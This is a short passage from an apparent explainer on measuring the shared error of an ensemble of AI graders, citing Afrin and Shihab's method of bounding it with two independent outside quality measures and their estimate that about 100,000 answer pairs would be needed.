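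The missing evidence has to come from outside the ensemble, such as from people or a program that checks answers, much as the robot had to ask its owner about the flowers. Afrin and Shihab show how to use two outside measures of quality with unrelated errors to put an upper limit on the shared error. They had 80 pairs of answers for this calculation on the mathematics problems, and the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.
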